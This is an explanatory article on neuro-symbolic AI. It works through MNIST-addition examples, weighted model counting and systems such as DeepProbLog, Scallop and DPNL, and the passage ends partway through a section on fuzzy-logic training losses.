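# Neuro-symbolic AI: how neural networks are combined with symbolic reasoning

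## What a neuro-symbolic system is

Neuro-symbolic AI is a family of methods that combine neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic components, which apply fixed rules to explicit symbols. The symbolic component can be a set of logical rules, a program interpreter, a constraint solver or a proof checker. The usual reason for combining them, given in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), is that each is weak where the other is strong. Symbolic methods reason soundly but break when information is incomplete and become intractable in complex settings. Neural networks cope well with noisy data but are hard to interpret and often lack explicit reasoning. A familiar example of a hybrid is Stockfish, which Scientific American describes as the best chess program today and which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

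### Networks and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, takes a list of pixel brightnesses as input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The last layer produces ten numbers, which a final step turns into probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

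At the outset the weights are random, and so are the answers. A loss function measures how far the output lies from the correct label, and calculus supplies the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program then moves each weight *w* a small step the other way:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and η sets the step size. After enough passes over enough labelled images, the network can identify digits in images it was not trained on.

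Nobody could write down exactly what a 3 looks like, but a neural network can learn to recognize one without such a description. Networks also have well-known drawbacks. In their survey *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), the computer scientist Vaishak Belle and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus point out that networks need a great deal of data, offer no easy place to insert expert knowledge, and do worse when conditions differ from those in training. A network's output is also a probability distribution over outcomes, some of which may violate a rule that the designer regards as absolute. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, use the example of a complicated network that computes the function *f*(*x*) = *x*. Once it becomes clear that the network is computing this function, the formula is preferable because it is right for every *x*, including values far outside the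 training data.

### Facts, rules and two handwritten digits

A symbolic system starts from knowledge that somebody has stated. Suppose the task is to look at two images of handwritten digits, *a* and *b*, and give the sum. (This is a standard test in the field, under the name MNIST addition, after a much-used collection of digit images.)

A *proposition* is a statement that is true or false, such as "image *a* shows a 3". A *predicate* is a statement with open places, such as digit(X, D), which means "image X shows digit D". Filling in X and D gives a proposition, so two images and ten digits give twenty propositions. An *interpretation* assigns a value to every symbol. Here it assigns true or false to each of the twenty propositions, so there are 2²⁰ interpretations, a little over a million. In most of them, at least one image shows no digit or several digits at once. Requiring each image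 to show exactly one digit leaves 100 interpretations.

Knowledge of addition comes in as an *if-then rule*:

`sum(X, Y, Z) if digit(X, M) and digit(Y, N) and Z = M + N`

The rule and the facts `digit(a, 3)` and `digit(b, 5)` form a *logic program*, a set of if-then rules and facts from which a machine derives further facts. The machine matches X to *a* and Y to *b*, reads off 3 and 5, and derives `sum(a, b, 8)`. The facts and the rule *entail* this conclusion, meaning that it holds in every interpretation in which they hold. The rule can also be used to infer a digit from the sum. If the sum is 8 and *a* shows a 3, then *b* must show a 5, because no other interpretation is consistent with the rule.

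A *solver* is a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, or shows that there are none. Given only that the sum is 8, a solver can list the nine remaining interpretations, from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0. If the sum is 19, it reports that none exists. Solvers for true-or-false problems of this sort are called SAT solvers. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can handle problems with millions of variables.

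The logic program can't process images by itself, however, so the symbol 3 needs a link to pictures of threes. That link is its *grounding*. The digit-reading network can provide it by giving `digit(a, 3)` a probability, say 0.9. A predicate that gets its probability or degree of truth from a network in this way is a *neural predicate*.

One could train that network on images with labelled digits and add the rule for addition afterwards. A more interesting approach is *weak supervision*, in which the training data label only the final answer. The network sees two images and the number 8, but no labels for the individual digits. The rule narrows the possibilities to nine pairs, and over many images with many different sums, the network can learn which shapes go with which digits. In some tasks of this kind, it can also learn a grounding (a mapping from images to symbols) that fits every label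 but isn't the one the designer intended.

### Where the two halves fit badly

Gradient training needs a slope, and a derivation has none. Nudge a weight in the digit reader and the derived sum stays at 8 until it jumps to 9. As d'Avila Garcez and Lamb put it, learning searches a continuous space and reasoning generally searches a discrete one. A good deal of the field's technical work consists of ways to get a training signal across that gap. (It does not follow that the symbolic component must itself have a gradient; Marra and colleagues list that belief among the field's misconceptions.)

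Symbolic systems also have weaknesses. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, name three: search spaces grow too large, symbols need precise definitions that many real concepts lack, and a rigid deterministic process handles ambiguity poorly. In a tutorial on combining language models with solvers, Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, says the solver is precise but "rigid" and "needs a formal model", while the language model is flexible but "unreliable at exact reasoning". The degree of unreliability varies with the language model and the year, but the solver always needs a formal model, which a person or another system has to write.

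In the digit example, a person wrote the rule. When nobody knows the rule, the system must propose one from examples. According to d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, a learner needs only one example to learn a statement about some case ("there is an *x* with property P"). A statement about all cases ("every *x* has property P") is easy to reason with, but the learner would in principle have to see every instance to be sure of it. In practice, the learner generalizes from the instances it has seen and may have to retract its conclusion. A *hypothesis* is an explicit rule, formula or program proposed to explain examples. It can agree with a thousand sums and fail on the next, so agreement with the examples does not by itself establish that it is an *exact hypothesis*, one that is correct on every admissible input.

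### A short history

Early AI researchers put their hopes in logic. John McCarthy argued for programs with common sense that would represent their knowledge of the world as logical statements. Belle and Marcus give three reasons why this proved so hard: almost no application has a complete formal description, few statements are true without exception, and much of the important information comes as images and sounds. Even a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels, with one proposition per pixel, has 2²⁵⁶ possible interpretations.

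Probabilistic logics dealt with the exceptions, but they had the same scaling problem and mostly did not specify where the probabilities came from. Bayesian networks, which are graphs of uncertain quantities and their dependencies, were a workable compromise that researchers could fit to data. Statistical relational learning built on them by combining logical relations with probabilities. It kept the computation manageable by limiting what the language could express, for instance to finite domains. Several of today's neuro-symbolic systems developed from that work and use a neural network to supply the probabilities.

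In a separate line of work that predates deep learning, researchers encoded logical rules in a network's own structure and starting weights. They also tried to prove that the network computed what the rules entailed.

Work on combining symbolic reasoning with deep learning grew quickly around 2017, once neural networks had become very good at vision and speech. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) compares 26 systems, which it calls an "alphabet soup". The oldest dates from 2016, and eight had appeared by the end of 2018. Researchers later built another kind of system, in which a language model translates a question into a formula or program and a solver or interpreter computes the answer.

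### Kautz's six kinds

The most widely used sorting comes from the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who presented it at the AAAI conference in 2020. In d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's account the six kinds are:

1. **Symbols in, symbols out.** An ordinary deep network whose input and output are symbols, as in translating text. (Some would call its inclusion a stretch, they note.)
2. **A symbolic problem solver with a neural core.** In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a tree search over moves works with a network.
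3. **Two specialists that exchange results.** A network detects objects or digits, and a symbolic system answers questions about them. DeepProbLog, a logic programming language with neural predicates, belongs here.
4. **Knowledge compiled into the training data.** The network learns from examples that embody symbolic knowledge. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb would add systems that translate the knowledge into a network's initial weights.
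5. **Rules as soft constraints.** A logical rule becomes a penalty in the loss function, as in Logic Tensor Networks.
6. **Symbolic reasoning inside the network.** In 2020 d'Avila Garcez and Lamb knew of no fully fledged example that could handle combinatorial problems.

A coarser division often works as well. *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design* (2025) separates *unified* systems from *hybrid* ones, whose neural and symbolic components remain distinct. Hybrid systems have practical advantages, for example in unification, the standard algorithm for fitting symbolic expressions together. Matching X to *a* in the addition rule is a simple case. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, who spent two decades on the unified approach, call unification notoriously difficult to implement in a network and concede that computing it symbolically is currently the most practical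 option.

### What deserves the name

The strict definition also comes from d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, who write that neuro-symbolic research "integrates in a principled way" the learning of neural networks with symbolic knowledge representation and logical reasoning. De Smet and De Raedt adopt this definition, describe it as the dominant view in the field's journal and conference, and build a formal definition of neuro-symbolic inference on it. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes a still narrower practice, in which an algorithm typically translates symbolic knowledge into a network and, ideally, a theorem shows that the network can reason with that knowledge.

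Under the broad definition, a language model that writes Python code and passes it to an interpreter is a neuro-symbolic system. Yang and colleagues include such systems in their survey. Kautz's page at the University of Virginia, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the subject as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools. Marcus goes further in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, counting Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as neuro-symbolic because, he says, its core is largely one big if-then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting.

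Both originators of the strict wording have since signed a broader statement, *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, August 2026). It allows the symbolic component to be any computer program, such as one that a language model uses as a tool. It also describes ordinary industrial software, in which hand-written code surrounds a learned model, as implicitly neuro-symbolic. According to the paper, industry developed this pattern largely without the academic field, and companies can ship products without formal neuro-symbolic methods.

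The choice of definition affects which approach gets credit for a system's success. Under the broad definition, the success of coding agents counts as evidence for neuro-symbolic AI, while under the strict one, much of it is evidence for language models plus competent software engineering. The broad definition matches how many people now use the word, but it covers so much that "neuro-symbolic AI works" becomes very hard to deny and therefore uninformative. People also dispute whether explicit symbols are needed at all.

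The other part concerns guarantees. Belle and Marcus ask in a footnote, without answering, whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver. A SAT solver that correctly reports "no solution" has ruled out every way of assigning true or false to the formula's variables. A Python interpreter only runs the program it is given, whether or not that program is right. Neither checks whether the formula or program captures the original question. Marra and colleagues point out more generally that a guarantee holds only relative to a *specification*, a formal statement of what an output or action must satisfy. It is therefore more useful to ask what a system's symbolic component guarantees, and whether the network learned anything from it, than whether the system counts as neuro-symbolic.

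### The main families

The methods differ mainly in what passes between the network and the symbolic component, and when. In one family, the network supplies probabilities for propositions and a logic program computes the probability of the answer, as in digit addition. Another family turns logical constraints into a penalty during training or enforces them on each output at run time. A third places a solver inside the training loop and uses a substitute for the gradient that the solver lacks. Rule learners instead use gradient descent to find if-then rules from examples. In other systems, a language model writes a program or formula and an interpreter or solver executes it. Finally, a network can propose candidates while a *verifier* rejects those that fail. A verifier is a program that checks a proposed answer, formula or proof against a specification or examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof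 uses this method for mathematical proofs, with the proof assistant Lean as the verifier.

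## Probabilistic logic over neural predictions

A digit-reading network outputs ten probabilities for each image, but the rule for addition needs two definite digits. The systems in this family therefore apply the rule to every combination of digits and add up the probabilities of the combinations that give the right answer. Adding only the most probable digit from each image would discard the network's uncertainty and leave no gradient for training.

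### From two images to one probability

Suppose the network gives image *a* a probability of 0.7 for a 1, 0.2 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 2, and gives image *b* 0.8 for a 2 and 0.2 for a 1. All other digits get zero to keep the arithmetic short, although real networks never output exactly zero. The training label is the sum of the two digits, 3.

The weight of an interpretation is the product of the probabilities of its two digits:

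| Image *a* | Image *b* | Weight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 3 |

The rule makes `sum(a, b, 3)` true in the first and last rows, so its probability is

*P* = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58

This calculation is *weighted model counting*: adding up the weights of all interpretations that make a formula true. (Logicians call such an interpretation a "model" of the formula. If every weight were 1, the result would be a plain count.)

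The rule still either selects a row or leaves it out, but which rows it selects doesn't depend on the network. *P* is a sum of products of the network's outputs, so it changes smoothly as they do, which is enough for gradient training.

### What the network learns from the label

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, here *L* = −ln 0.58 ≈ 0.545. It would be zero if the network assigned probability 1 to a pair that adds up to 3.

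The derivative of *P* with respect to the probability of one reading is the total probability of the readings of the other image that give the correct sum. For "*a* is a 1" it is 0.8, the probability that *b* is a 2. For "*a* is a 7" it is zero, since no digit added to 7 makes 3. Dividing this derivative by −*P* gives the derivative of the loss.

The network can't adjust these probabilities one at a time, however, because they must add up to 1. A function called softmax computes them from the last layer's raw scores. Working the derivative back through the softmax gives a simple formula:

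∂*L*/∂(score) = (current probability) − (probability given the label)

The second term is the reading's share of the 0.58. Pairs in which *a* is a 1 contribute 0.56, so the probability that *a* is a 1, given that the sum is 3, is 0.56/0.58 ≈ 0.966.

| Reading | Probability | ∂*P*/∂*p* | ∂*L*/∂*p* | Probability given the label | ∂*L*/∂(score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −1.38 | 0.966 | −0.266 |
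| *a* is 7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.200 |
| *a* is 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.34 | 0.034 | +0.066 |
| *b* is 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −1.21 | 0.966 | −0.166 |
| *b* is 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.17 | 0.034 | +0.166 |

Training moves each score against its gradient, so the scores for "*a* is a 1" and "*b* is a 2" rise and the others fall. The network learns that *a* is not a 7 even though nobody labelled that image. The score for "*a* is a 2" also falls, although that reading is compatible with the label, because "1" explains the label much better. If the training program could move the scores directly, one step of size 1 would raise *P* from 0.58 to about 0.67. (EM-NeSy, a 2026 method, uses the probabilities given the label as training targets.)

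The update would be the same if *a* were really a 2 and *b* a 1. The network would then become more confident in two wrong readings, and only other training pairs could correct it. Some labels are much more informative than others. A sum of 0 can only come from two zeros and a sum of 18 only from two nines, whereas ten pairs add to 9. An untrained network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 initially gives a sum of 3 the probability *P* = 0.04. From that label it learns only that neither digit is above 3.

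### The general definition

De Smet and De Raedt define neuro-symbolic inference so that this calculation is a special case. Take a formula φ and the set Ω of all interpretations ω. A *logic function* *l*(φ, ω) picks out the interpretations of interest. In true-or-false logic it is 1 where φ is true and 0 elsewhere. A *belief function* *b*(φ, ω), which depends on the network's weights θ, gives the degree of belief in each interpretation. Inference means computing the integral of their product:

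*F*(φ) = ∫ *l*(φ, ω) · *b*(φ, ω) d*m*(ω)

The measure *m* specifies how large a set of interpretations is. If there are finitely many interpretations and *m* simply counts them, each one has size 1 and the integral becomes a sum:

*F*(φ) = Σ *l*(φ, ω) · *b*(φ, ω) = the sum of *b*(φ, ω) over every ω in which φ is true

This is weighted model counting. In the digit example, φ is `sum(a, b, 3)`, *b* is the weight column of the first table and *F*(φ) is 0.58. When the symbols are true-or-false and the designer treats them as independent, the weight of an interpretation is the product of one factor per symbol, which is *p* if the symbol is true and 1 − *p* if it is false.

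The integral is needed when some symbols stand for continuous quantities, such as temperature, and the calculation is then called weighted model integration. Fuzzy logics, in which a statement can be partly true, fit the same template with a different *l*.

De Smet and De Raedt leave open how a system learns from *F*. They also concede that finding the single most probable interpretation, a common task, would require a maximization on top of the integral. Their definition also doesn't cover how much computation *F* requires, so two systems can have the same *F* even if one computes it in milliseconds and the other can't compute it at all.

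### Four systems

Four systems from this family appear often in the literature. They differ in what the user can express and in how accurately they compute the sum.

| System | Language | Semantics | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | ProbLog, a version of Prolog with probabilities | Exact probability that the program entails the query | Answering queries; training on labelled answers |
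| Semantic loss | A propositional formula over the network's outputs | Exact probability that the formula is true | An extra term in the training loss |
| NeurASP | Answer set programs | Probability spread over all solutions of the program | Puzzles, defaults and exceptions |
| Scallop | Datalog, a database language, with recursion, negation and aggregation | Usually only the *k* most probable proofs | Larger programs inside a deep-learning pipeline |

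*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) adds one construct, the neural predicate, to an existing language in which facts have probabilities. The line `nn(m_digit, [X], Y, [0,...,9]) :: digit(X, Y)` declares that a network named `m_digit` supplies the probabilities for `digit(X, Y)`. The task needs only one other line, the rule for addition.

In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, a longer version of the paper, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) trained this program on pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. For comparison, they trained an ordinary convolutional network to choose among the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog was right on 97.2% of test pairs and the plain network on 93.5%. With 300 training pairs, the figures were 67.2% and 23.6%, although DeepProbLog's results varied widely between runs. The plain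 network had to learn arithmetic as well as digits, so the gap largely reflects the benefit of giving DeepProbLog the addition rule. When the digit reader was reused without further training in a program for adding two-digit numbers, 93.4% of the sums were correct.

In the same experiments, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 60% of the training labels with random numbers. DeepProbLog still reached 92.9% accuracy, against 52.7% for the plain network. They then added a rule stating that a label might be random, with an unknown probability. Training estimated that probability at 0.618, fitting a number in the logic program along with the network's weights.

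**Semantic loss.** *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses weighted model counting to train a network to satisfy a constraint, rather than to answer a query. The user writes a constraint α on the network's outputs, and training adds a penalty proportional to −log *P*(α), where *P*(α) is the probability of satisfying α if each yes-or-no output were sampled independently with its predicted probability. The constraint is propositional, meaning that it refers to a fixed list of outputs. DeepProbLog works in a first-order framework, as *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out, so a rule with variables can apply to any image.

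The simplest constraint is that exactly one class is true. If three classes each have a probability of one third, the probability that exactly one is true is 3 × ⅓ × ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 0.44. With outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.96. The penalty therefore favours confident predictions, and it can be computed for unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues used it to raise accuracy on handwritten digits from 78.5% to 98.4% with only 100 labels. An older penalty that only rewards confident predictions reached 96.3%, so most of the gain for this simple constraint didn't depend on logic.

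The logic mattered more when the output had structure. Xu and colleagues trained a network to mark the edges of a shortest path in a small grid. Adding semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. But 30% of outputs still violated the constraint, because the penalty applies only during training.

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) attached neural networks to answer set programs. Such a program describes a problem, and a solver lists its solutions, called stable models. The language handles defaults well because a general rule can hold until a known exception overrides it. If one reading of the images leads to several solutions, they share its probability equally, so a reading with probability 0.6 and two solutions contributes 0.3 to each.

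Their Sudoku experiment shows how logic can correct perception. A network trained on 15 images of Sudoku boards read 15% of test boards without a mistake. Rejecting readings with a repeated digit in a row, column or box raised that to 49%, and also requiring the puzzle to have a solution raised it to 71%. With 25 training boards, the network alone read every test board correctly. For variants of Sudoku, the user adds a rule and keeps the same network.

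Rader and Russo (2025), in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, warn that a problem can have hundreds of thousands of solutions, and that listing every one is slow and can leave the network with an uninformative gradient. They add that many tasks, such as addition, don't need such an expressive language.

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) deliberately gives up exactness. It attaches a tag to each fact and combines the tags as it derives new facts. The user chooses what the tags record, commonly the *k* most probable proofs, with *k* = 1 by default. With *k* = 1, Scallop would keep 1 + 2 in the digit example and drop 2 + 1, giving 0.56 instead of 0.58. The error is small here, but it depends on how probable the dropped proofs are, which *k* doesn't control.

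Li and colleagues tested Scallop on a maze game in which the player must reach a flag without meeting a ghost. A neural network identified what was in each cell, and a short program searched for safe paths. The system succeeded in 99.4% of tests after 50 games of training, while a purely neural player reached 84.9% after 50,000. The neural player had to learn the goal of the game from rewards alone, whereas the Scallop program already specified it.

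These systems also differ in ease of use. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepProbLog and Scallop with DomiKnowS, a Python framework for logical constraints. DeepProbLog requires the programmer to turn raw data into queries by hand, and Scallop requires knowledge of Datalog. In DomiKnowS, each symbol can have its own labels and loss, which helps when some intermediate symbols are labeled.

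### What exact counting costs

Two single digits have 100 possible interpretations, and two *N*-digit numbers have 10²ᴺ, which is a hundred million when *N* is 4. Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard in general, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class that includes counting the solutions of a logical formula. A counter has to account for every solution, whereas a SAT solver can stop at the first one it finds.

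DeepProbLog and semantic loss try to keep the cost down by compiling the formula into a circuit. The 2018 DeepProbLog paper explains this with a burglar alarm. An earthquake (probability 0.2) or a burglary (0.1) sets off the alarm, and Mary calls if the alarm sounds and she hears it (0.5). The formula is

hears AND (earthquake OR burglary)

It is tempting to replace AND by multiplication and OR by addition, which gives 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15. That is wrong, because it counts the case of an earthquake together with a burglary twice. The compiler rewrites the formula so that the branches of every OR exclude each other:

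hears AND (earthquake OR (no earthquake AND burglary))

Substituting the probabilities now gives the correct result, 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14. The branches of every AND must also share no variables, or multiplying their probabilities would be wrong.

DeepProbLog also uses this circuit to compute the gradient, by passing pairs of a probability and its derivatives through it. Adding two pairs adds both parts, while multiplying them multiplies the probabilities and combines the derivatives by the product rule. In the alarm example, the resulting probability is 0.14, and its derivatives with respect to the probabilities of earthquake and burglary are 0.45 and 0.4.

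Compiling a circuit takes longer than evaluating it, so reusing circuits saves time. Single-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. In the 2019 experiments, preparing a circuit for this task took about 0.01 seconds, and evaluating it together with the network took 0.002 seconds. For the largest program, a simplified poker game, these steps took 1.3 and 0.05 seconds.

The time to evaluate a circuit grows only in proportion to its size, but the size can grow exponentially with the formula. Marra and colleagues nevertheless object to the conclusion that such methods can't scale, because much depends on the structure of the problem. In multi-digit addition, for example, a person adds column by column and carries a 0 or a 1, and the probabilities can be added up in the same way. For a given digit of the sum, each column has 20 combinations to consider, because there are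 two possible carries and ten possible upper digits, which together determine the lower digit. Two eight-digit numbers have 10¹⁶ joint readings, yet this method needs only 160 terms. A general-purpose system that runs out of time on this easy task has failed to exploit the structure of addition.

### Cheaper ways to get the sum

KLay reorganizes a compiled circuit so that a graphics processor can evaluate many of its nodes in parallel. Lobster does something similar for Datalog programs. Both run the same computation faster, but Marra and colleagues caution that this removes neither the combinatorial problem nor the computation needed to build a large circuit.

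**Sampling.** Another option is to estimate the gradient from a random sample of interpretations. The classic method, REINFORCE, raises the probability of sampled interpretations that give the right answer. Its gradient estimates are correct on average but vary a lot from one sample to the next. IndeCateR reduces that variation when the symbols are independent, and EXAL samples explanations of the label and reweights them.

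In *DPNL*, Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) compared sampling with exact inference on identifying plant species from photographs of leaves, using three features and a fixed decision tree. REINFORCE, the sampling method, reached 79.6% accuracy in about 7 minutes, and exact inference with their own system, DPNL, reached 80.8% in about 10 minutes. The features have only 120 combinations, so exact inference took little computation and sampling could save little time. DeepProbLog scored 43% after more than an hour. It also computes exact probabilities, so its lower accuracy can't come from the inference method as such. The gap more likely reflects the training set-up or the way the task was encoded.

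A-NeSI trains a second neural network to predict the result of the probabilistic inference. The symbolic program generates the training examples. Each query then takes one quick pass through the network. The speed barely depends on the length of the input numbers, but nothing guarantees that a prediction is close to the true probability.

DPNL uses lazy search instead of building a circuit. It fixes one symbol at a time and calls an *oracle*, code supplied with the task, to check whether the outcome is already settled. The oracle reports that every completion gives the label, that none does, or that it can't determine the outcome yet. DPNL searches further only in the last case.

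An approximate version, ApproxDPNL, keeps a lower and an upper bound on *P* and can stop early. In the digit example the bounds start at 0 and 1:

1. Fix *a* to 7. No digit can bring the sum down to 3, so this whole branch fails, and the upper bound drops by 0.2 to 0.8.
2. Fix *a* to 1. The outcome is still open, so the search moves on to *b*.
3. With *b* as a 2 the sum is 3, and the lower bound rises to 0.56. With *b* as a 1 it is 2, and the upper bound drops to 0.66.
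4. Stop here, or continue with *a* as a 2, after which both bounds meet at 0.58.

Stopping after the third step gives an interval from 0.56 to 0.66. Its midpoint, 0.61, is certain to be within 0.05 of the true probability. The gradient has no such guarantee and can be further off.

Valentin and colleagues compared the systems on sums of two *N*-digit numbers. Each entry shows the accuracy on test sums and the reasoning time per training example:

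| System | *N* = 2 | *N* = 4 | *N* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 91.0%, 0.48 s | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL (exact) | 91.0%, 0.030 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | timed out |
| ApproxDPNL (fixed time limit) | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
| Scallop (top *k* proofs) | 82.6%, 0.024 s | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI (most accurate variant at *N* = 4) | 89.5%, 0.021 s | 65.8%, 0.027 s | 70.2%, 0.035 s |

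At *N* = 2, DPNL does the same exact calculation as DeepProbLog about 16 times faster, and the approximate version is faster again with no loss of accuracy. At *N* = 8 its accuracy varied enormously between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points against 3 for A-NeSI, which was also more than 50 times faster. The comparison at *N* = 4 is harsh on A-NeSI, because all the systems had a short training budget. Its developers report 92.6% there after 100 passes through the data on a graphics processor. (All systems trained for longer at *N* = 8, which is why A-NeSI does better there than at *N* = 4.)

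In a harder test, the systems had to decide whether a 9 × 9 grid of digit images was a valid Sudoku. There are 10⁸¹ ways to read the grid, and exact DPNL timed out. With a digit reader trained in advance, the approximate version was right 75.7% of the time and A-NeSI 72.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so neither is reliable. Checking a grid of known digits is trivial, but this task is hard because the systems must sum over uncertain readings of 81 cells at once.

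### Independent predictions

All the calculations above multiply the probabilities for the two images, which treats the digits as independent. Given both images, learning that *a* is a 1 would not change the network's probabilities for *b*. This is reasonable for two unrelated handwritten digits.

Predicting each digit independently also rules out some joint distributions. Suppose the evidence suggests that the digits are either (1, 2) or (2, 1), with equal probability. Separate outputs can't represent that. If each image gets 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "2", the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) get a probability of 0.25 each, and the probability of a sum of 3 is only 0.5. Training on the label 3 can raise it to 1 only by making the network assign all the probability to one order, whether or not the images justify that. This is one way a network can learn the wrong symbols and still produce the right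 sums.

DeepProbLog's basic random choices are independent, but its rules can make concepts depend on each other. Marra and colleagues therefore list as a misconception some critics' view that independence is a limit of neuro-symbolic systems in general. In the alarm program, for example, Mary and a second neighbour, John, each call only if the alarm sounds. The alarm sounds with probability 0.28, and Mary hears it with probability 0.5 and John with 0.4, so Mary calls with probability 0.14 and John with 0.112. If the calls were independent, both would happen with probability 0.016. The program gives 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.056, more than three times as much, because both calls have the same cause.

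A designer could do the same with the digits. One network could look at both images and output a probability for each of the 100 pairs, or a second network could predict *b* given a value for *a*. Other systems build the dependence into the belief function. For example, Neural Markov Logic Networks score whole interpretations by the formulas they satisfy, and neurosymbolic diffusion models generate the symbols jointly. Separate predictions remain common because they require fewer probabilities. Ten true-or-false symbols need ten probabilities if they are independent, but 1,023 if each combination can have its own.

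## Logical constraints as training losses and as run-time checks

Weighted model counting sums over interpretations, and there can be far too many to add up. Fuzzy logic avoids the sum by treating each output of the network as a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true), then using simple arithmetic to compute the degree of truth of a whole formula. Training can then push that degree towards 1. This takes little computation, but it treats the outputs as degrees of truth instead of probabilities, and the trained network can still break the rule. Other methods check or restrict the output every time the system runs.

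### Truth as a degree

Fuzzy logics usually compute "not *a*" as 1 − *a*. They differ in how they compute AND and OR:

| Logic | *a* AND *b* | *a* OR *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(*a*, *b*) | max(*a*, *b*) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(*a* + *b* − 1, 0) | min(*a* + *b*, 1) |
| Product | *a* · *b* | *a* + *b* − *a* · *b* |

If every input is exactly 0 or 1, all three agree with ordinary logic. In between they can disagree a lot. De Smet and De Raedt use the rule "happy implies coffee or publication", meaning that happiness requires at least one of the two. Let happy be 1 and the other two 0.5. One can read "*a* implies *c*" as "not *a*, or *c*", and "not happy" is 0 here, so the rule is exactly as true as "coffee or publication":

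- Łukasiewicz: min(0.5 + 0.5, 1) = 1
- Product: 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75
- Gödel: max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5

The same numbers can instead be treated as independent probabilities. The rule fails only if there is neither coffee nor a publication, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the rule holds with probability 0.75.

The Łukasiewicz answer makes sense if 0.5 is an amount, such as half a cup of coffee and a paper accepted subject to revisions. Two half-met conditions add up to one that is fully met. If 0.5 is a chance, then one day in four brings neither, and a value of 1 is wrong. (It would be right if coffee and publications never came on the same day, because the chances of mutually exclusive events add up. Gödel's 0.5 would be right if they always came together.)

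The product operators match the independent probability here because each proposition occurs only once. They give 0.75 for "coffee or coffee", although its probability is still 0.5. Two ways of writing the same rule can therefore produce different losses. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection. However, fuzzy logic is sound without a compiled circuit, and *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) reports that it generally takes less computation than probabilistic reasoning.

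### From a rule to a loss

**Logic Tensor Networks** (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) represent each object as a list of numbers, which neural predicates such as "is a chair" take as input. To evaluate "for all *x*", the system computes the formula for every object in the data and combines the results. Training maximizes the truth of the rules. The later software library, described in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), builds every logical operator from standard TensorFlow operations, so TensorFlow computes the gradient automatically.

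*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives an example of what such a loss teaches. Given an image with two objects, a network assigns 0.9 to the first being a chair and 0.95 to the second being part of the first. For the second object, it assigns 0.5 to "cushion" and 0.1 to "armrest". The rule is that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. With product operators, the rule has a truth value of 0.612 over all pairs of objects. The derivative of this truth value is 0.77 with respect to "the second object is a cushion", 0.43 with respect to "the second object is an armrest" and −0.43 with respect to "the first object is a chair". Training therefore mainly increases the network's confidence that the second object is a cushion, although nobody labelled it.

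**Semantic-based regularization** uses the same idea, where "regularization" means adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. According to van Krieken and colleagues, it applies the fuzzy penalty to kernel machines, an older type of learning system, and averages the truth of a rule over the objects.

**DL2** measures violation instead of truth, from 0 for a satisfied constraint up to infinity. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives its translation rules:

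- *x* ≤ *y* becomes max(*x* − *y*, 0)
- AND becomes addition
- OR becomes multiplication, so a disjunction costs nothing once one branch holds

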